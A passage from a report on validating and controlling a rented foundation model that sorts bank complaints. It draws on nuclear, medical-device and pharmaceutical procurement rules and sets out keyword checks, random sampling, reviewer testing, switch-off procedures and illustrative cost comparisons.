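3. Identify the critical characteristics, which are the features that, once verified, give reasonable assurance that the part will do its job. The opening time is critical and the colour of the casing isn't.
4. Choose a way to verify each critical characteristic, and a pass mark.
5. Carry out the checks and keep records that another engineer could follow.

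The buyer can verify a characteristic in four ways, each with limits:

| Method | What the buyer does | Main limit | Nearest equivalent for the complaints software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and inspections | Tests the part after delivery | Checking the part number and certificate is not enough | Running labelled messages through it |
| Supplier survey | Checks the supplier's controls over the critical characteristics | Not enough alone if the supplier's quality programme is undocumented or ineffective | Reviewing how the software company tests its releases |
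| Source verification | Watches the supplier make or test the part | Cannot show how developers built existing software | Watching the provider test a new model version |
| Performance record | Studies how the part has worked elsewhere | Needs another method alongside it | Comparing other banks' records of missed complaints |

A supplier's certificate counts as evidence only if the buyer has traced the part to its maker and checked the maker's controls over the feature in question. Under the same rule, a bank would not treat a SOC 2 report as evidence about missed complaints.

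Software made the process harder because a software fault, unlike wear in a breaker, is a design error that is present from the start and may appear only in unusual conditions. EPRI's working group therefore added "dependability" to the characteristics a buyer must verify, and concluded that no single method, including testing, was enough. Many digital devices would need tests, a supplier survey and a performance record together, but a simple digital gauge with one function and thousands of units in service could pass without a visit to the manufacturer.

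This precedent is less permissive than it looks. EPRI traced most problems with digital equipment to buyers who treated devices as "black boxes", and wanted engineers to know enough about how the devices worked to anticipate failures. According to another EPRI guide, a buyer who lacks the design information has to find it through research and reverse engineering. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from reverse engineering its models.

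The process can also end with the plant rejecting the product. EPRI warns that a product with a critical shortcoming may be impossible to dedicate at any cost. The NRC (2022) confirmed in a draft guide that its staff consider EPRI's method acceptable, but plants have not always followed such methods properly. In 1991 the NRC's *Licensee Commercial-Grade Procurement and Dedication Programs* reported that inspectors had found plants omitting key steps.

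### Off-the-shelf software in medical devices

A company that builds a heart monitor on a commercial operating system doesn't control how the developer writes or updates that system. The US Food and Drug Administration calls such a component off-the-shelf software. Under its *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), the company is still responsible for the safety of the device.

The maker should document more when a failure could cause more harm. The enhanced level of documentation applies if a fault could create a probable risk of death or serious injury. An operating system in a pump that delivers heart drugs would need that level, while the same system in a device that prints exercise records would probably need only the basic one.

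The maker assesses this risk before it adds any safeguards. Otherwise it could install an alarm, declare the device low-risk, and avoid producing evidence of whether the alarm was enough.

At either level, the maker should identify the exact version, assess the risks, test the software inside the device and list its known defects. At the enhanced level, the maker should also show that the developer's methods were sound and that the maker can cope if the developer changes or abandons the software. If the maker cannot get that assurance and the remaining risk is unacceptable, the FDA warns that the software may not be appropriate for the device. A developer that won't reveal its methods to customers can send them to the FDA in confidence, much as vendors can with Colorado's insurance regulators.

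The FDA also recommends that a device check its software version whenever it starts. If the version is wrong, the device should ideally warn the operator and shut down to a safe state. The agency has issued guidance on off-the-shelf software since 1999 and revised it in 2023 to reduce paperwork, according to RAPS's *FDA updates off-the-shelf software guidance to reflect least burdensome approach*. The guidance is not binding.

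### Generative AI in medicine factories

European medicines regulators have drafted rules specifically for AI. PIC/S's *Annex 22* is a proposed addition to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice. It covers AI in critical applications, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. PIC/S is an international scheme through which medicines inspectorates cooperate.

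The draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. Factories should not use generative AI or large language models in critical applications. They may use them in other applications, but qualified and trained staff must be responsible for making sure the outputs are suitable. A factory could use a language model to draft a canteen notice for someone to check, but not to decide whether a batch of tablets passes inspection.

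Two other rules in the draft would be useful to the bank. The first requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the factory has to know how well the old process worked. Software that misses 1% of complaints would pass if the bank's staff used to miss 2%, but fail if they missed 0.5%. The bank therefore has to measure its staff's miss rate before it stops sorting by hand. The second asks factories to consider having a model answer "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

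Annex 22 is not final. Its consultation closed on 7 October 2025, and no adopted text had replaced the draft by August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), which sells AI services to drug companies. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still treated it as a draft on 19 October. In early November the PIC/S Committee supported setting up an AI expert group, according to a news item published with Pütz's *AI in the GMP Environment*.

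The exclusion of language models may not last. GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations* reports that many who responded to the consultation wanted rules based on risk instead of a ban on particular technologies. The European Medicines Agency has been reassessing the exclusion and scheduled a workshop on the annex for summer 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. A risk-based rule could allow a language model in a critical step if a chemist verified every output. A ban has the advantage of not relying on the chemist to stay alert after a long run of correct outputs.

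### Where foundation models fit badly

These regulators all start with how a component is used and what harm its failure could cause. The buyer verifies the features that matter. If it can't verify them, it limits what the component is used for until a failure would do only tolerable harm. If it can't limit the use enough, it uses something else.

Foundation models are harder to accept on these terms than circuit breakers. An engineer can test a breaker against its rated opening time, but no specification lists the messages that a foundation model will recognise as legal complaints. EPRI also expects buyers to identify the functions that a device must not perform. The bank can't list every unwanted thing that a general-purpose model could do, such as promising a refund that the customer isn't owed.

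Testing a sample is also less informative for a model. The NRC lets a buyer test a few items from a batch if the supplier made them all under essentially the same conditions, since one piece of steel can then represent the rest. Customers' messages vary too much for this, as the example of the executors' complaints showed.

Nuclear plants can also control when a part changes. EPRI advises a plant to assess each new software revision before accepting it, and lets the plant keep the old one if it works well enough. A bank that rents a model cannot count on being able to assess a new version before it takes effect, or to keep the old one.

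Past performance may not carry over either. EPRI counts a device's history only if it is documented, long enough, successful and relevant, meaning that similar software did a similar job. Even if millions of people use a model to write emails, that is little evidence that it can spot a complaint. Another bank's record with the same prompts and model version would be better evidence, though it would lose much of its value when the version changed.

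EPRI warned that most commercial vendors are unlikely to do much extra work for nuclear power because it is a small part of their business. Banks are in a similar position with model providers, so they have to rely heavily on compensating controls, which are safeguards around a model that make up for what the bank doesn't know about it.

### Limiting what the complaints software may do

The bank can begin by listing the software's permitted tasks and sorting them by how much harm an error would do and how easily staff could reverse the error. The OCC's framework also bases controls on the consequences of errors.

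| Task | If the software gets it wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send ordinary queries to the right department | A day's delay | Yes | Occasional checks |
| Draft a reply | Wrong date or another customer's details | Only before it goes out | A person checks names, dates and amounts, then sends it |
| Decide which messages are complaints | Missed legal deadline | Partly, with a late reply and compensation | Keyword check, random sample and switch-off rule |
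| Reject a complaint or pay a refund | Customer loses a remedy, or the bank loses money | Often not | Software has no permission to do it |

Following the FDA's approach, the bank should rate each task before taking the controls into account. The list also defines what the validation covers. Using the software later to rank customers by how likely they are to leave would be a new use, which the evidence about complaints doesn't cover.

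The bank should enforce these limits in its own systems rather than rely on the prompt, because a model may not follow an instruction. Software without an account that can send email cannot send a reply, whatever the model outputs.

A deployer can also set limits that cap its possible losses without knowing anything about the model. Suppose the bank later lets the software pay refunds of up to $50, with no more than 100 a day. The bank could then lose at most $5,000 a day, or $15,000 if staff take three days to notice a fault. The software company can also cap its spending on the model. It pays about $110 a day, so a daily cap of $300 would stop a bug that sent the same message thousands of times. Once the cap is reached, the remaining messages must go to staff, or the cap itself will cause missed complaints.

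### How many misses the extra checks would catch

In the running example, the software misses 300 of the 30,000 complaints a year. The bank adds a simple rule that looks for phrases such as "complaint", "ombudsman" and "still waiting". Suppose that, in a test on old messages, the rule catches 60% of legal complaints and wrongly picks out 5% of other messages. Staff read every message that the rule picks out but the software does not flag. These include about 48,500 harmless messages a year, which take about 400 hours to read at 30 seconds each.

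A reviewer also reads 100 messages a day, chosen at random from those that neither the software nor the rule flagged. There are about 920,000 of these a year, so the reviewer sees 4% of them, which takes another 300 hours. The number of complaints still missed is:

300 × (1 − *c*) × (1 − 0.04)

Here *c* is the share of the software's misses that the rule catches. At $40 an hour, the two checks cost $28,000 a year.

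| *c* | Rule catches | Reviewer finds | Still missed | Cost per complaint found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (errors are independent) | 180 | 5 | 115 | $150 |
| 10% (errors mostly overlap) | 30 | 11 | 259 | $680 |
| 0% (rule misses all the same ones) | 0 | 12 | 288 | $2,300 |

The rule's overall success rate of 60% does not determine *c*, because the rule misses 12,000 complaints a year and all 300 of the software's misses could be among them. Some overlap is likely, since a message such as "I have rung three times about my late husband's account" contains none of the rule's words and may also be hard for the software.

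Nuclear engineers call this problem common-cause failure. A second copy of a controller protects a plant if a component in the first wears out, but not if the software has an error, because both copies will have it. Engineers have recognised this danger for many years, according to an EPRI report. A keyword rule is a cruder detector than a second language model, but it may catch more of the first model's misses because it works so differently.

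The bank can estimate *c* by running the rule on complaints that it knows the software missed. If the lawyers' tests have found 20 of these and the rule catches six, the estimate is 30%. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 12% to 54%. At the software's 1% miss rate, finding 20 misses takes about 2,000 labelled complaints, so most banks will need to pool their results or add to the list over time.

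If each missed complaint costs the bank $500 in compensation, the checks save more than they cost when the errors are independent but lose money when the errors mostly overlap. This comparison leaves out the harm to customers and the checks' value as alarms, which depends less on *c*. Suppose an update raises the software's miss rate from 1% to 10%. With *c* at 60%, staff would go from finding one missed complaint among the rule's picks every two days to finding five a day. Even with *c* at 10%, they would go from one every twelve days to almost one a day.

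The random sample catches few complaints, but it is the only check that can reveal misses the rule would never pick out. With *c* at 60%, the reviewer would find a real complaint only about once every eleven weeks, so she will probably start to skim. The bank can hide five known complaints a week among the messages and count how many she spots. If she finds four of the five, the bank should assume that the sample contained about a quarter more misses than she reported. Under a similar rule in the Annex 22 draft, a factory that tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision should monitor that person's performance like any other manual process.

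### Switching the software off

The bank also needs a way to stop the software quickly, and someone with the authority to use it. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, argues that this authority must exist before an incident, since a model can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions before anyone notices a pattern. A workable procedure for the complaints software would settle the following:

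- **Who decides.** The complaints manager on duty can stop the software without asking anyone, and only a more senior manager can restart it.
- **What triggers a stop.** The bank sets thresholds in advance, such as three missed complaints in a month's random sample, or a model version in the logs that nobody at the bank approved.
- **How it stops.** The bank's own mail system stops sending messages to the software and puts them in a queue for staff. The switch should not depend on the vendor answering the phone.
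- **What staff check afterwards.** They reread the messages that the software handled since the last good test, starting with those that the keyword rule picks out. If the fault went unnoticed for two weeks, that is about 38,000 messages, or 315 hours of work.

The bank can calculate how often a threshold would cause a false alarm. With *c* at 60%, the reviewer finds an average of about 0.4 missed complaints in an ordinary month, and would find three or more by chance about once in eleven years. If the miss rate rose to 10%, she would find about four a month, so a threshold of three would have roughly a 75% chance of stopping the software within the first month. The keyword rule would usually reveal the change sooner.

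Once the software is off, sorting a day's messages takes three people. If only one is free, she can start with the 180 or so messages a day that the keyword rule picks out, which takes about 90 minutes and covers 60% of the complaints, then spend the rest of her day on the other messages. She will fall further behind each day, so this works only for a short outage and only if the legal deadline is weeks away. The bank should practise a full day without the software about twice a year, because people who never sort messages forget how.

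### What banks do now

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) describes an April 2026 survey of 230 US banking professionals. The survey doesn't show how many banks lack a kill switch, a way to stop a model immediately. It is the source of the figure in the June 2026 headline of Crosman's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (2026), which suggested that most banks could not stop a failing model.

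Wolters Kluwer asked respondents in which area of AI incident response their institution was least prepared, and reported four answers. About 38% named reporting AI failures to regulators and 34% named kill-switch protocols, for a total of 72%. Someone at a well-prepared bank would still have had to name a weakest area, and if everyone had answered at random, half would have chosen one of those two. Wolters Kluwer's press release (2026) confusingly described the 34% as saying that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place".

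The company sells compliance software to banks, so it benefits if they feel unprepared. Most respondents were senior, and their banks ranged from under $1 billion to over $50 billion in assets. But they gave individual opinions, and several may have worked at the same bank.

In the same survey, 35% of respondents said the hardest AI vendor risk to manage was ongoing monitoring and detecting changes in performance, and 27% said it was the transparency of vendors' models. Respondents most often chose automation bias, the tendency of reviewers to accept a system's output, as the greatest human risk (34%). Wolters Kluwer thinks training alone can't fix it, and recommends holding reviewers accountable for their decisions and rewarding quality as well as speed.

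The published questions did not cover whether a bank runs a second detector, samples the messages its software ignored, or has practised a shutdown. Nobody appears to have published how many banks use such controls.

### When to use something else

A bank should not use a closed model if an error could do serious harm that nobody can undo and no check would catch it in time. It should also avoid one where the law requires the exact reasons for a decision, as it does for loan refusals, or where the bank can't collect enough cases to test it. The alternatives are a model with published weights, a simpler model, or people. For the complaints software, rough yearly costs might be:

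| Option | Yearly cost | How the bank would spend it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | $68,000 | $40,000 for the model, $28,000 for the checks above |
| Model with published weights | $185,000 | $53,000 for two rented servers, $104,000 for half an engineer's time, $28,000 for the same checks |
| Simple classifier | $77,000 | $17,000 for labelling, $16,000 for an engineer, $44,000 for reading extra flags and a random sample |
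| Sorting by hand | $333,000 | 8,300 hours of staff time |

These figures are illustrations, not market prices. They assume servers cost $3 an hour, engineers $4,000 a week and lawyers $100 an hour, and they leave out the software company's own charges.

A bank that switches to a model with published weights still needs the same checks. The extra $117,000 a year mostly buys stability, which is worth more for a system that must run without interruption than for one whose work three people can do instead. A software company with twenty bank customers could split the cost of the servers and the engineer among them for under $8,000 each.

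A simple classifier learns from past messages which words and phrases tend to appear in complaints, then estimates the probability that each new message is a complaint. It runs on an ordinary computer and always gives the same message the same score, and an engineer can see which words raised that score. The bank can also choose how to balance missed complaints against harmless messages flagged by mistake. If the classifier missed 3% of complaints at first, the bank could lower the threshold until it missed only 1%, but it would then flag a tenth of harmless messages, or 97,000 a year. The bank would have a model it can understand, but its staff would spend about 800 hours a year reading those messages.

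The classifier can't write replies, which is where a language model saves the most. If a draft saves ten minutes on each of 30,000 replies a year, the bank saves 5,000 hours, or $200,000. If the classifier does about as well as the closed model on the labelled messages, the bank could use the classifier to find complaints and the closed model to draft replies. A person reads each draft before it goes out, so most of the closed model's mistakes could be caught, but nobody may look again at a complaint that the software fails to flag.

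Sorting by hand would cost the bank $333,000 a year, nearly five times as much as the closed model with its checks, and people miss complaints too. If staff missed 2%, they would miss 600 a year. Doing without a model makes more sense for rare and serious decisions. If 200 customers a year accuse the bank's own staff of theft and each case takes half an hour to read, reading them all takes 100 hours and costs $4,000, so even a perfect model would save the bank very little.
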